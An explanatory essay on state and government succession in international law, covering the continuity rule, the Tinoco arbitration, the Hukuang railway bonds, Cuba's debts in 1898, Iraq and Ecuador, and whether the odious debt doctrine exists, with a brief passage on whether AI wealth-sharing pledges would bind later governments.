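# Whether New Governments Keep Their Predecessors' Obligations: Repudiation, Succession and Nationalization

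## What a government can leave to its successor

Governments borrow money, sign treaties, license companies to drill for oil and make public promises. Many of these commitments run for decades, longer than most governments last. A thirty-year bond will fall due under different ministers, possibly under a different constitution, and occasionally after the country that issued it has ceased to exist. New governments usually pay or negotiate easier terms, but some deny that the old commitments bind them. Revolutionary Russia, for example, disowned the Tsar's foreign debts in 1918.

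### The state and its government

A *state* is a lasting legal person, such as Mexico or Russia, and a *government* is whoever runs it for the time being, though ordinary speech blurs the two. The *Montevideo Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among American countries that lawyers still use as a working definition, lists four requirements for a state: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to deal with other states. A state still meets the government requirement when one set of rulers replaces another. Lawyers generally treat a country as the same state even after its government has collapsed.

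When a finance minister signs a loan, the borrower is the state. Buchheit, Gulati and Thompson (2007), in *The Dilemma of Odious Debts*, compare the state to a company, which still owes what it borrowed even if its managers, directors and eventually all its shareholders change. But a company that cannot pay can go bankrupt, and its shareholders do not have to cover the shortfall. A state has no bankruptcy court to go to, and its later citizens keep paying the debt through their taxes. Under the general rule that debts survive a change of government, Corazon Aquino's government inherited the dictator Ferdinand Marcos's debts when she replaced him in the Philippines in 1986.

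An election replaces a country's rulers under its own rules. In a coup, a small group, often from the army, seizes office but leaves most institutions in place. A revolution removes the institutions too, and sometimes changes the country's name. Coups and revolts are both *irregular leadership changes*, meaning that the new leader entered office outside the established rules. All of these changes count as *government succession*, since the state continues to exist. Oosterlinck, Panizza and colleagues, in *Odious Debts*, name China and the Soviet Union among the most prominent countries to refuse old debts, and both did so after a revolution. On the usual legal account, neither revolution should have changed what the country owed, because the state remained the same.

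In a *state succession*, by contrast, one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory. This happens when a state breaks up, a region secedes, a colony becomes independent, one state absorbs another, or two states merge. The United States absorbed the Republic of Texas in 1845 and, as Buchheit and his co-authors note, had to settle the Texan debts. After a break-up, other countries sometimes accept one of the parts as the same legal person as the old state. That part is called the *continuator state*, as Russia was after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. State successions are rarer than elections but not extraordinary. Weidemaier and Gulati (2015), in *The Relevance of Law to Sovereign Debt*, point out that the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and almost four times as many in 2014.

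*Nationalization* transfers a firm or an industry to state ownership or control. It can happen without a change of state or government. The firm may keep its name, staff and contracts, but the people now running it did not sign those contracts.

### What there is to inherit

Debt is the most familiar obligation a government inherits, and it matters a good deal who the creditor is. A bond is a tradable promise to pay whoever holds it when payment falls due. Its holders may number in the thousands and change daily. *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default* (Tomz and Wright, 2013) explains that researchers often cannot tell who or where the holders are, so most class a debt as external if the state issued it in a foreign legal jurisdiction or in a foreign currency. A bank loan, by contrast, has a few named lenders who can meet to negotiate.

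Other loans come from governments, or from bodies that governments own, such as the World Bank. These creditors do not normally sue in national courts. According to *Sovereign Default*, by Ams, Baqir and colleagues, the parties can expect to settle disputes through diplomats and officials. Twenty-two lending governments coordinate their dealings with debtors through an informal group, the Paris Club. A new government that wants relief from such a loan is asking a favour of another state, which may want something other than money in return.

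A *concession* is a right that a state grants a firm to extract a resource, such as oil, or to operate something, such as a railway or a city's water supply. It typically runs for decades, because the firm has to spend heavily at the start and earn the money back slowly. Once the firm has sunk the wells or laid the track, it cannot take them elsewhere. With a concession, a successor government inherits a continuing relationship with a company it may dislike, on terms it did not negotiate, and often over a resource that voters regard as theirs.

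States also inherit treaties. Treaties stay in force when a government changes, but the position is much less straightforward when the state itself changes. A 1978 convention on succession to treaties sets different rules for different kinds of succession. Dumberry (2015), in *State Succession to Bilateral Treaties*, argues that the convention's treatment of bilateral treaties after secession and break-up is incoherent.

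The last kind of obligation is the one-sided promise, where a state commits itself without getting a signature, or anything else, in exchange. It sounds too flimsy to bind anyone, yet it can. In 1974 France announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by saying so. The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), the work of a United Nations body of legal experts, draws general conditions from that case and others:

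- The declaration must be public and must show a will to be bound.
- It must come from someone with authority to commit the state. A head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister has that authority automatically; other officials may have it within their own field.
- Its terms must be clear and specific. Where there is doubt about their scope, the narrower reading wins.
- The state may not revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on what the declaration itself provides, on how far others have relied on it, and on whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

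These are guiding principles rather than a treaty, but in at least one of the supporting cases, the commitment survived. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent a note recognizing Venezuelan sovereignty over Los Monjes, a small archipelago. The note was later held void under Colombian law because the minister had lacked the power to issue it, but Colombia has still not challenged the commitment internationally.

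### Default, repudiation and expropriation

Newspapers use these three words loosely, and the differences bear on what a creditor can expect next.

A *default* is a failure to pay on the agreed terms, whether or not the debtor admits owing the money. In August 1982 Mexico stopped repaying its foreign banks and opened talks on new terms, but it did not deny the debt. Many defaults are similar. Tomz and Wright observe that some states, with or without their creditors' agreement, pay late or only in part rather than renounce the whole sum.

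The boundaries of the term "default" are unclear, and Ams and colleagues propose three grades. A technical default is a minor breach that the market ignores, such as late paperwork. A contractual default is a serious breach, typically a payment more than 30 days overdue. A substantive default costs creditors money although the debtor has broken no contract. Greece's debt exchange of March 2012 was a substantive default, because Greece missed no payment under it but its creditors took deep losses. Counts of defaults vary with the definition used. The *BoC–BoE Sovereign Default Database* (Beers, Ndukwe and Charron, 2023), kept by the central banks of Canada and England, includes exchanges on worse terms for the creditor, so its totals will exceed any tally of missed payments alone.

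*Repudiation* goes further, because the new government declares that the obligation does not bind it at all. In 2008 Ecuador claimed that two bonds from an earlier government were illegitimate and pledged not to pay them. (The best-known argument of this sort is that a debt is *odious*, meaning that a ruler ran it up without the population's consent and against its interests, and that the lender knew this.) The next year Ecuador offered to buy the bonds back. More than 90 per cent of the creditors took part, and the country escaped nearly two-thirds of the debt. Even a flat refusal to pay can therefore be the first step in bargaining with creditors. Ams and colleagues suggest that governments seldom repudiate debts because doing so causes all the damage of a payment default and may cause it before any payment is due.

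*Expropriation* is a state's taking of private property or contract rights, with or without compensation. In March 1938 Mexico expropriated the property of foreign oil companies. The losses fell on owners, whereas in 1982 they fell on lenders. *Sovereign Defaults and Expropriations* (Eden, Kraay and Qian, 2013) draws the same distinction in studying developing countries since the 1970s, treating default on private foreign creditors and expropriation of foreign direct investment as separate events.

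The Mexican seizure was also a nationalization, since the oil industry passed to the state. Expropriation and nationalization overlap, but a state can nationalize a railway by buying it at the market price from a willing seller, and it can expropriate a large estate and give the land to private farmers.

### Why a state is hard to sue

If a company stops paying its debts, a creditor can sue, win a judgment and have the company's property seized. When the debtor is a foreign state, *sovereign immunity* can block each of these steps. This immunity is a rule of customary international law, which develops from what states consistently do out of a sense of legal duty.

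Under the older, "absolute" rule of state immunity, a court could not hear a case against a foreign state without that state's consent. Courts in continental Europe began to relax the rule early, and American and British courts followed in the second half of the twentieth century. Under the "restrictive" rule that now prevails, a state has no immunity from suit over its commercial acts. The US Supreme Court decided in 1992, in a case against Argentina, that issuing bonds is commercial, so a bondholder can usually get a judgment. The former owner of a seized oilfield may have more trouble, because taking property on a state's own soil looks like an act of government rather than trade.

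Collecting on the judgment is harder, for reasons Weidemaier and Gulati describe. Creditors may generally seize a state's commercial assets but not its governmental ones, such as embassies and warships. A court has no power over assets in another country, so a state can protect its property by keeping it at home. Most state-owned companies count as separate legal persons, so a government in default can keep selling oil abroad through a national company whose cargoes its creditors may not seize. In 2012 creditors had an Argentine navy ship held in a port in Ghana, but an international tribunal ordered its release that December. A state may waive some of its immunity in the loan contract, but courts have been wary of enforcing the broadest waivers. On this account, a judgment mostly acts as a partial embargo, making it awkward for the state to do business abroad in its own name. Weidemaier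 and Gulati report the general view that this gives a state only a modest reason to pay.

For these reasons, injured foreigners have often turned to their own governments. Under the remedy called *diplomatic protection*, one state holds another responsible for a wrong done to one of its nationals and pursues the matter by diplomacy, arbitration or other peaceful means. The International Law Commission's *Diplomatic Protection* (2006) traces the idea to the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, who argued in 1758 that whoever ill-treats a citizen indirectly injures the citizen's state. Individuals then had practically no standing in international law, so lawyers could bring a claim only by treating the injury as the state's own. The commission acknowledges that this was a fiction and an exaggeration.

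A Greek businessman named Mavrommatis held concessions from the Ottoman authorities for public works in Jerusalem. After the First World War, Britain took over Palestine, and he complained that the new administration had disregarded his rights. He could not bring Britain before the Permanent Court of International Justice himself, so Greece did it for him. The court said in 1924 that a state taking up a national's case in this way is "in reality asserting its own right".

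Under that doctrine the right belongs to the state, so the state may decline to press the claim, settle it for little or drop it for reasons unrelated to the case, and international law gives the citizen no remedy. Recovery may therefore depend on politics in both countries. The claimant must also have held the nationality of the claiming state throughout and must normally have tried the local courts first.

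This dependence has since lessened. Many investment treaties now let a foreign investor bring a claim directly. The United States steered disputes of this kind towards courts and arbitration, partly to relieve its officials of pressure to intervene for disappointed creditors, according to Cuniberti (2014) in *Weidemaier on Sovereign Immunity and Sovereign Debt*. But an investor whose country has no such investment treaty is still in roughly the same position as Mavrommatis.

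### Promises to share the wealth from AI

An *AI sharing pledge* is a promise, made before anyone knows who will control advanced AI, to share part of the resulting wealth or benefits with others. A company might promise to give away a portion of its profits above a very high threshold, or a government might promise to share the gains with poorer countries. Such a promise costs little to make and falls due only if the technology has made somebody extremely rich. By then the state may have nationalized the company, or another party or a junta may have taken office, and those in charge will have to bear the cost of a promise they never made. The intended beneficiaries are also in a weaker position than bondholders, because they will usually have paid nothing and signed nothing, and may be unable to name the sum they are owed. The International Law Commission's principles on one-sided promises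 apply only to states, so they do not cover a company's announcement, though they could cover a head of government's pledge if its terms were clear and specific. Even then, a fundamental change of circumstances counts in favour of withdrawal, and a government could plausibly argue that the arrival of advanced AI is such a change.

### The changes of control and the questions they raise

| Change of control | What changes hands | The question it raises |
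|---|---|---|
| Election | Office, under the country's own rules | Who pays? The state owes what it owed before, so the doubt is whether the new ministers will choose to honour it. |
| Coup | Office, outside the rules | Who is bound? The new rulers inherit old promises, and later governments may dispute the ones they make themselves. |
| Revolution | Office and institutions together | Who is bound, when the new rulers deny any connection with the old order? |
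| Break-up, including secession and independence | Territory, which two or more states now divide | Who pays, and in what shares? Is one part the continuator state? |
| Absorption or merger | Territory, which passes to an existing or a new combined state | What passes? Debts, treaties and concessions may each have a different fate. |
| Nationalization | Ownership or control of a firm | Who is bound by the firm's promises: the firm, the state or both? |

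## Deciding whether the state has changed or only its government

Elections, coups and revolutions leave the same state in place, and under customary international law that state keeps its obligations whoever governs it. Feinerman (2007), in *Odious Debt, Old and New*, quotes the usual wording of this continuity rule from a 1906 digest by the American jurist John Bassett Moore: "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". When states break up or merge, different and much less settled rules apply, so anyone judging whether an old obligation still binds first has to work out which kind of change has happened.

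### Why obligations outlive governments

The main reason for the rule is practical. According to Buchheit and colleagues, no commercial lender would lend to a state if the next administration could lawfully disown the loan. A government that could not bind its successors could borrow only for as long as lenders expected it to last, which in an unstable country might be a few months.

It also seems fair for later citizens to pay the debts they inherit, since they also inherit and use the territory and the railways. Feinerman describes a related doctrine of "acquired rights", under which a change of rulers should disturb private interests no more than necessary. A new government may still cancel those rights, but it has to compensate the people who held them.

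Thomas Jefferson thought that the living should not have to pay the debts of the dead. In 1789 he worked out from life tables that a person of 21 could expect to live another 34 years, and proposed that no public debt, law or constitution should last longer than that. Buchheit and colleagues reply that people are born and die all the time, so there is no date on which one generation hands over to the next. The argument that it is fair to hold later generations to a debt fails when a ruler has stolen the money, and the debate over odious debts starts from such cases. The practical argument for repayment has some force even then, because lenders often cannot tell in advance what a ruler will do with a loan.

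Feinerman reports a minority view that rejects the rule, holding that a new government is so separate from the old one that it inherits none of its obligations. Revolutionary governments, including the Soviet one, have acted on versions of this view. Most states that defend the rule are creditors and most that reject it are debtors, so both groups have a stake in the question. But the rule has far more support among courts and scholars.

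### Telling the two kinds of succession apart

A state succession occurs when responsibility for a territory passes from one state to another. If it has not passed, only the government has changed, however violently. The 1987 *Restatement*, a standard American summary of the law quoted by Buchheit and colleagues, adds that a change in the form of government or its ideology makes no difference. Iran, for example, remained the same state when it went from a monarchy to an Islamic republic in 1979. Useful evidence includes whether the country keeps its seat in international organizations and whether other states go on applying its treaties.

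Losing territory does not normally end a state either. When South Sudan seceded in 2011, Sudan continued as the same state with less land, while South Sudan was a new state. The continuity rule therefore applied only to Sudan.

### The Tinoco arbitration

The classic case on changes of government comes from Costa Rica. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, used the army to overthrow President Alfredo González. He called an election, won it by about 61,000 votes to 259, and introduced a new constitution that June. By 1919 he had lost his popularity. He left for Europe in August, and his government fell the next month. Its successors restored the 1871 constitution. In August 1920 their congress passed a Law of Nullities, which annulled every contract the executive had made with private parties under Tinoco.

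The Royal Bank of Canada stood to lose 998,000 colones it held in banknotes from Tinoco's last weeks, and an oil company stood to lose its concession to explore four of the country's eight provinces. Both companies were British-owned, so Britain took up their claims, and it agreed with Costa Rica to let William Howard Taft, the chief justice of the United States and a former president, decide them. His award, which most lawyers call the Tinoco arbitration, is in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

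Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had never headed a real government, because he had taken power in breach of the 1871 constitution. Taft replied that every revolution breaks the old constitution, so by that reasoning no revolution could produce a government. He looked instead at whether Tinoco's government had control, asking whether everyone within its reach recognized its authority and whether any rival claimed to be the government. For about two years the courts had sat, the legislature had passed laws and no rival had appeared on Costa Rican soil. Taft concluded that Tinoco had run "an actual sovereign government", whose acts could bind the state.

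Costa Rica also pointed out that Britain had never recognized Tinoco's government. Twenty other states had, but the United States had refused, and its wartime allies had followed. Taft treated recognition as evidence of whether a government was in control. He gave the American refusal little weight because it was based on how Tinoco came to power, which had little bearing on whether he held it. Britain's own non-recognition did not bar its later claim, because the restored government had not relied on it in any way that would make the claim unfair.

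After rejecting these general defences, Taft put aside the Law of Nullities and the 1871 constitution. He then asked whether each claim would have been valid against Tinoco's own government, and found that neither would have been.

Taft rejected the bank's claim because he held that it had to show that it had supplied money for legitimate government use, and it could not. In July 1919, when people in the capital already knew that Tinoco was about to leave, the bank accepted a deposit of a million colones in improvised notes. In August it paid out $200,000. Half went to Tinoco for expenses on his "approaching trip abroad", and half went to his brother José Joaquín as four years' advance salary for a post as minister to Italy. The bank knew that the brothers would live on this money in exile.

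The bank did receive a $100,000 mortgage in exchange for its notes. The restored government had obtained the mortgage, over José Joaquín's estate, from his widow after he was killed in the street that August. Taft ruled that Costa Rica could not refuse to recognize the bank's loan and also keep what it had recovered by pursuing the money.

The oil concession failed because Congress had not followed the required procedure. The contract fixed the company's royalty at 25 cents a ton and exempted it from most future taxes for up to fifty years. Tinoco's own constitution required the two chambers of Congress to sit together to make decisions about taxes, but the Chamber of Deputies had approved this contract alone. Tinoco had once vetoed a tax exemption for an insurance company on the same ground. The oil company had spent some 200,000 colones on exploration, besides the cost of its machinery.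 Taft accepted that it had acted in good faith, but he held the whole contract invalid because the tax terms were too central to remove.

Taft's general holding did Costa Rica almost no harm, since both claims failed anyway. An award formally binds only the two states in the case, but this one has still been influential. Campaigners often cite the bank's defeat as a precedent for refusing a dictator's debts. Ludington, Gulati and Brophy (2010), in *Applied Legal History*, show that it is a poor one. Alexander Sack's 1927 definition of odious debt, as campaigners usually read it, begins with a despotic regime, whereas Taft thought the character of the regime irrelevant and looked at what the bank knew about this particular payment.

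### The Hukuang railway bonds

As president, Taft had wanted the United States to share in financing China's Hukuang railway. In 1911 the imperial government borrowed £6 million for the line from British, German, French and American banks and issued bonds to the public. Revolution broke out soon afterwards. The Republic of China paid interest on the bonds until the mid-1930s and then stopped. The bonds matured unpaid in 1951, two years after the Communists founded the People's Republic.

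American bondholders sued the People's Republic in an Alabama court in 1979, the year the United States recognized it. China returned the court papers and asserted that no foreign court could try it. Because China did not defend itself, the court entered a default judgment, and in September 1982 it awarded the holders more than $41 million. Feinerman notes that the court dealt with the succession question in one paragraph. It quoted Moore's rule from a single 1927 case and concluded that the People's Republic owed what the emperors had borrowed.

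When the bondholders tried to collect, the dispute became a diplomatic one. The Eleventh Circuit's appeal decision, *Jackson v. People's Republic of China* (1986), recounts that Deng Xiaoping personally raised the judgment with the American secretary of state, George Shultz, in February 1983. China threatened "corresponding measures" if anyone seized its property, and its foreign minister handed over a note denying any duty to pay the external debts of earlier Chinese governments. American officials persuaded China to hire lawyers and then supported its request to set the judgment aside. The United States ordinarily insists that new governments honour old debts, but in this case it also had its relationship with China to protect.

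In October 1984, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama granted the request and dismissed the case, *Jackson v. People's Republic of China*. The judge reasoned that foreign states had absolute immunity in American courts from the year of the loan to the year it fell due. Congress passed a narrower rule only in 1976, and he found no sign that it was meant to apply retroactively. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed the decision. The judge's reasoning is no longer good law, because the Supreme Court held in *Republic of Austria v. Altmann* (2004) that the 1976 act can apply to earlier conduct.

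Neither the dismissal nor the appeal decided that China did not owe the money. The 1982 judgment is weak authority that it did, because the court heard only one side and later withdrew the judgment. Feinerman quotes a 1983 article in the *People's Daily* that largely conceded that only the government had changed, calling the People's Republic "the continuation of the old China" in international law. The article argued that a revolutionary government could refuse this sort of debt anyway. The holders received nothing from the suit, and Oosterlinck and colleagues report that China still refuses such debts, with no apparent effect on its borrowing costs.

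The continuity rule determines whether a state owes a debt, but not whether anyone can make it pay. A creditor who relies on the rule also needs either a court that will hear the claim and assets to collect, or a debtor with its own reasons to pay.

### Debts of a government that lost

Creditors of rebels who lose a civil war are usually in a much worse position than creditors of a government like Tinoco's, which had no rival. The Confederate States of America governed much of the American South for four years and sold bonds backed by cotton to investors in Britain and elsewhere. After the Confederacy was defeated in 1865, the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution barred both the federal government and the states from paying any debt "incurred in aid of insurrection or rebellion". Congress made the former Confederate states ratify the amendment before they could return to full membership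 in the Union, and the cotton bondholders went unpaid.

The difference is fairly clear under Taft's test. The Confederacy controlled territory that the government in Washington never stopped claiming and eventually took back. Taft made the same distinction when he discussed an earlier Mexican claim, in which neither General Miguel Miramón nor Emperor Maximilian had counted as Mexico's government because their opponent, Benito Juárez, had held most of the country throughout.

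The individual southern states were different, since Texas and Tennessee existed both before and after the war. Ludington and colleagues describe how the US Supreme Court sorted their wartime acts by purpose. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the Court let Texas recover federal bonds that its wartime military board had sold to support the rebellion. The buyers had reason to be suspicious because the bonds had traded below their normal value. In *Keith v. Clark* (1878), a Tennessee tax collector refused to accept notes that a state-chartered bank had issued during the war. The Court sided with the noteholder because the bank had been doing ordinary business and the collector had the burden of proving that the notes had financed the war.

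These decisions rest on American constitutional law, and the winning side wrote the amendment, so they are not direct evidence of an international rule. They do suggest that when one side loses a civil war, loans made to it for weapons are probably worthless, while claims arising from the ordinary work of local government have some chance of being paid.

### Treaties after a change of government

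A change of government does not by itself affect a treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main code on the subject, does not list such a change among the grounds for ending a treaty, and it does not let a state use its own domestic law as an excuse for breaking one. Taft made a similar point in the Tinoco award when he wrote that an American court must follow a later statute that overrides a treaty, but an international tribunal would ignore the statute and apply the treaty.

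The new government may, however, withdraw from a treaty in any way the treaty allows. Iran under the Shah signed a treaty of amity with the United States in 1955. The treaty remained in force after the 1979 revolution, and each country later relied on it in suing the other. The United States gave notice in October 2018, and the treaty ended a year later, as its terms provided. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the convention normally lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must then give twelve months' notice.

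New rulers sometimes argue instead that circumstances have changed fundamentally. The convention allows this argument only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary used this argument in the 1990s to try to escape a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Communist governments had signed the treaty, and Hungary pointed to the political upheaval since. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that political conditions were not closely enough connected to the treaty's purpose, and that the treaty remained in force.

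### When a public declaration binds later governments

A state's one-sided promises also survive a change of government, provided that they bind the state in the first place. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand brought the Nuclear Tests cases against France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but its president and ministers announced several times during 1974 that the current series would be the last. That December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements bound France. It closed the cases because nothing was left to decide.

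France has kept its promise not to test in the atmosphere, but the promise did not cover underground tests, which a later president, Jacques Chirac, resumed in 1995. New Zealand asked the court to reopen its case, and the court refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests. This outcome fits the International Law Commission's 2006 principles, which recommend reading such promises narrowly.

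A public statement alone does not bind a state. In 1975 the president of Mali told a journalist that his country would accept a mediation commission's findings on its border with what is now Burkina Faso. Judges of the same court held in 1986 that this created no obligation, because the two neighbours could easily have signed an agreement and had not. France had been addressing the whole world, and exchanging signatures with every state was hardly practical.

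If a declaration binds the state, a new government inherits it like any other obligation, and the commission's limits on withdrawing it still apply. A campaign pledge or party manifesto does not bind the state, because a candidate has no power to commit it.

### A procedure for classifying a case

1. Identify who made the promise, on what date and under which law. A promise by a company or a city is not automatically a promise by the state.
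2. Ask whether responsibility for the territory has moved to another state. If it has not, apply the continuity rule. If it has, take each resulting state separately.
3. If the promise came from rulers who had seized power, check whether they controlled the country and whether a rival government was contesting it.
4. Test the promise against the law in force when they made it. Look at who had to approve it and, for a loan, at what the lender knew about the use of the money.
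5. Read the text for a lawful way out, such as a notice period.
6. Only then ask which court could hear a claim, and what a winner could collect.

People most often go wrong at the second step, by judging from appearances. In 1997, after a rebellion, Zaire became the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with a new flag and president, but it was still the same state with the same debts. Czechoslovakia's division at the start of 1993 looked much calmer. Václav Klaus remained Czech prime minister, but the state that had signed the treaties and borrowed the money no longer existed.

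Other mistakes come from using the answer to one question to settle another. Some investors treat a foreign government's refusal to recognize a regime as proof that its contracts are void, although Taft gave such a refusal little weight. Others assume that once a regime counts as a government, all its contracts are valid, but the oil company in Costa Rica lost its concession even after establishing that the regime was a government. People can also mistake a dismissed lawsuit for a finding that nothing was owed, when the court may have decided only that it could not hear the case, as in Alabama.

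## Testing a claim that a debt is odious

Under the continuity rule, a population can end up repaying money that a dictator borrowed to buy guns to use against it. The usual argument for an exception is that such a debt is odious and binds only the ruler who incurred it. Most versions of the argument go back to Alexander Sack, a Russian émigré lawyer who published a treatise in French in 1927 on what happens to public debts when states change.

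### Sack's conditions

Buchheit and colleagues find three conditions in the treatise, and a debt is odious only if it meets all of them:

- A despotic power contracted the debt.
- Its purpose was not in the general interests or needs of the state.
- The lender knew that the money would not benefit the nation as a whole.

A loan to a dictator for a useful bridge is therefore not odious, and neither is a loan to an elected government for a useless one. A debt is also not odious if the lender honestly believed a false account of how the money would be spent. If a debt meets the conditions, the lender can pursue the fallen ruler for it but not the country.

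Sack wanted an international tribunal to hear these claims. The new government would have to prove that the money had gone to purposes against the population's interests and that the lender had known this when it lent. The lender could then try to rebut this. According to Ludington and Gulati's *A Convenient Untruth*, Sack thought the defence should succeed only in exceptional cases, where the debt was odious beyond dispute. The new government's burden of proof is heavy, because fallen dictators rarely leave honest accounts and the best evidence of what a lender knew is in the lender's own files. In the Tinoco arbitration, by contrast, Taft had put the burden on the bank.

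Scholars disagree about whether Sack required the old regime to be despotic. Cheng (2007), in *Renegotiating the Odious Debt Doctrine*, counts only two conditions, a hostile purpose and a lender who knew of it, and attributes a third, that the population had not consented, to other writers. Sack's proposed procedure gives this reading some support, since the new government had to prove how the old one used the money and what the lender knew, but apparently not that the old regime was despotic. Elected leaders also steal borrowed money, and if Sack set only two conditions, their successors could use the defence too.

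It is also unclear whether the doctrine covers a change of government alone. Ludington and Gulati say that Sack required a change of territory, while Megliani (2024), in *The Odious Debt Doctrine*, reads him as covering both state and government succession. Iran argued before the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal that a contract from the Shah's time was odious. Buchheit and colleagues report that the tribunal declined in 1996 to decide whether the doctrine existed, but remarked that the concept applied only to state succession. If that is right, a country that has only replaced its dictator cannot use the doctrine.

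Sack's reputation matters to the argument because international courts may treat the writings of the most highly qualified scholars as secondary evidence of the law. Ludington and Gulati searched the archives and found that he was neither a former tsarist minister nor a leading international lawyer, though campaigners often describe him as both. Before the treatise he had written mostly about banking and currency, and he generally took the side of creditors. Reviewers admired his research, but several doubted that he was describing existing law. One of them, Thomas Baty, pointed out that a despot's banker could easily get round the test by stipulating that part of the loan was for blackboards and test tubes.

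### Cuba in 1898

Campaigners cite Cuba more often than any other precedent. Spain had issued bonds on the island's behalf, pledged Cuban customs duties and other taxes to repay them, and guaranteed them itself. Much of the debt came from fighting Cuban rebels between 1868 and 1878 and from expeditions to Mexico and Santo Domingo. Estimates of the total in 1898 range from $406 million to $520 million. The United States defeated Spain that year, and the two countries spent the first two weeks of their peace talks in Paris arguing over who should inherit the debt.

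Spain proposed to transfer Cuba to the United States along with any debts that Spain had lawfully contracted for the island's service or charged to its treasury. Ludington and colleagues, who reconstruct the talks from the treaty records, show that the Americans replied mainly with an accounting argument. Spain had controlled Cuba's finances, Cuba had no legal power to borrow, and there was no evidence that the money had gone into Cuban projects. Before 1861 the island's revenues were well above its expenses, and it began to run at a loss only when Spain spent those revenues on its wars. The Americans concluded that the debt was really Spain's.

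They added a moral argument only after that, saying it would be unjust to make Cubans pay for the suppression of their own independence movement. They also said the lenders had known what they were financing and had accepted the risk.

Spain offered to let arbitrators divide the debt, with the United States responsible only for money spent on improvements in Cuba. The American negotiators asked President William McKinley whether they could at least encourage the Cubans to accept that part. He told them to accept none of the debt and not to encourage Cuba to accept any.

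Under the treaty, Spain gave up Cuba, and neither Cuba nor the United States took on the debt. Spain, as guarantor, had to deal with the bondholders, most of whom were French or British. The United States paid Spain $20 million for the Philippines, which Megliani regards as disguised compensation. Spain never accepted the American argument, and in 1909 it asked independent Cuba for a contribution. Cuba refused, citing the treaty.

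The Cuban case is weak support for Sack's test. The Americans did complain that Spain had imposed the debts without the Cubans' consent, but Ludington and colleagues find that the Americans never disputed Spain's right to borrow on Cuba's behalf as its sovereign. The Americans also refused the entire debt, although Cheng points out that some of it dated from years of peace and prosperity. Nobody invited a Cuban to the talks. The American victory probably explains the outcome better than any legal principle does.

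### War debts and other precedents

Conquerors have often refused to repay the loans that their enemies used to fight them. Britain annexed the Boer republics of South Africa in 1900 and announced that it would not repay what they had borrowed since the war began, though it later paid holders of some Boer war notes up to a tenth of their value. These cases do not depend on whether the defeated government was despotic. Anyone who lends to one side in a war takes the risk that it will lose, and the winner has an obvious reason not to repay loans that funded its enemy. Cheng argues that several supposed precedents for odious debt, including the Cuban one, are better understood as war debts.

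Poland is a closer match, because the Treaty of Versailles relieved it in 1919 of debts that Germany and Prussia had incurred to settle Germans on Polish land. But Sack himself thought this was a mistake. The United Nations lawyers who drafted the 1983 convention on state debts considered an article on odious debts but left it out because states had behaved too inconsistently to support one.

### Iraq after 2003

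When an American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein in 2003, Iraq owed about $125 billion according to Buchheit and colleagues, or $140 billion according to Cheng. Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy secretary of defence, told the Senate that much of the borrowed money had gone on weapons, palaces and instruments of oppression. The free-market Cato Institute and the charity Oxfam both argued for cancellation. In November 2004 Iraq's National Assembly called the debts odious at the request of a committee chairman, who cited Sack as a "former Russian Minister".

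Iraq's government negotiated instead. That same month the Paris Club agreed to cancel, in stages, 80 per cent of what Iraq owed its members, and Iraq then sought similar terms from other creditors. Its finance minister, Ali Allawi, later described the odious debt argument with some sympathy, but the government had chosen not to base its request on it.

There were good reasons for that choice. To get a ruling, Iraq would have had to find a court willing to hear the claim and then produce evidence about each loan. It also needed new credit, and Cheng observes that countries in this situation have often had to repay something to get it. Iraq was already in a strong position because the United States did not want Saddam's creditors seizing the oil revenue meant to pay for reconstruction, and the UN Security Council had shielded that revenue from them. For the lending governments, a settlement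 based on what Iraq could afford avoided a precedent that other countries might use against them.

The idea of odious debt may still have helped Iraq. Oosterlinck and colleagues report that, according to observers, awareness of it mattered in the negotiations. It is hard to say how much, because Iraq's poverty and American pressure also strengthened Iraq's case.

### Ecuador's debt audit

In 2008, Ecuador publicly declared that two of its bonds, due in 2012 and 2030, were illegitimate. It had issued them in 2000 in exchange for older bonds in default. A commission appointed by President Rafael Correa to audit the country's debts alleged that officials had issued the bonds without proper legal authority and on terms that harmed the country. Creditors received about 35 cents per dollar of face value in the buyback that followed.

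The bonds would probably have failed Sack's test. A civilian government had issued them, and it would have been hard to show that investors knew of any misuse. "Illegitimate" is a broader label, which Megliani says can cover loans that break national law or are objectively unfair. Oosterlinck and colleagues have reservations about the audit's contents. No court had to rule on the audit, because most of the bondholders sold. They were choosing between 35 cents on the dollar now and a long dispute with a government that might never pay, so selling does not show that they agreed with the audit.

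### Whether there is any such rule

Oosterlinck and colleagues say that odious debt may be "the most famous legal doctrine never to have existed". They know of no tribunal that has explicitly recognized it. A rule of customary international law needs consistent state practice, but states have often paid debts that look odious, such as those King Leopold II of Belgium took on to fund his brutal rule of the Congo.

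Ludington and colleagues find almost no support in American practice for requiring that the borrowing government was despotic, but a good deal for considering how it used the money and how the lender behaved. That might justify a different and more flexible doctrine than Sack's. Oosterlinck and colleagues describe rare historical cases in which investors paid less for debts labeled odious than for the same country's other debts. At that time, a bond's prospectus clearly stated what the money was for, which most no longer do.

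On this evidence, a new government may find the argument useful in bargaining but would be unwise to rely on it in court.

The obvious moral objection to leaving the law as it is is that a bank can finance a dictator's crimes and then collect repayment from his victims. But a new exception could hurt the same people. The legal scholars Albert Choi and Eric Posner argue that if courts refuse to enforce some loans, lenders will put less money into useful things such as infrastructure. They also argue that supporters of the doctrine have not shown that its benefits would usually outweigh this harm.

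### Three proposals for reform

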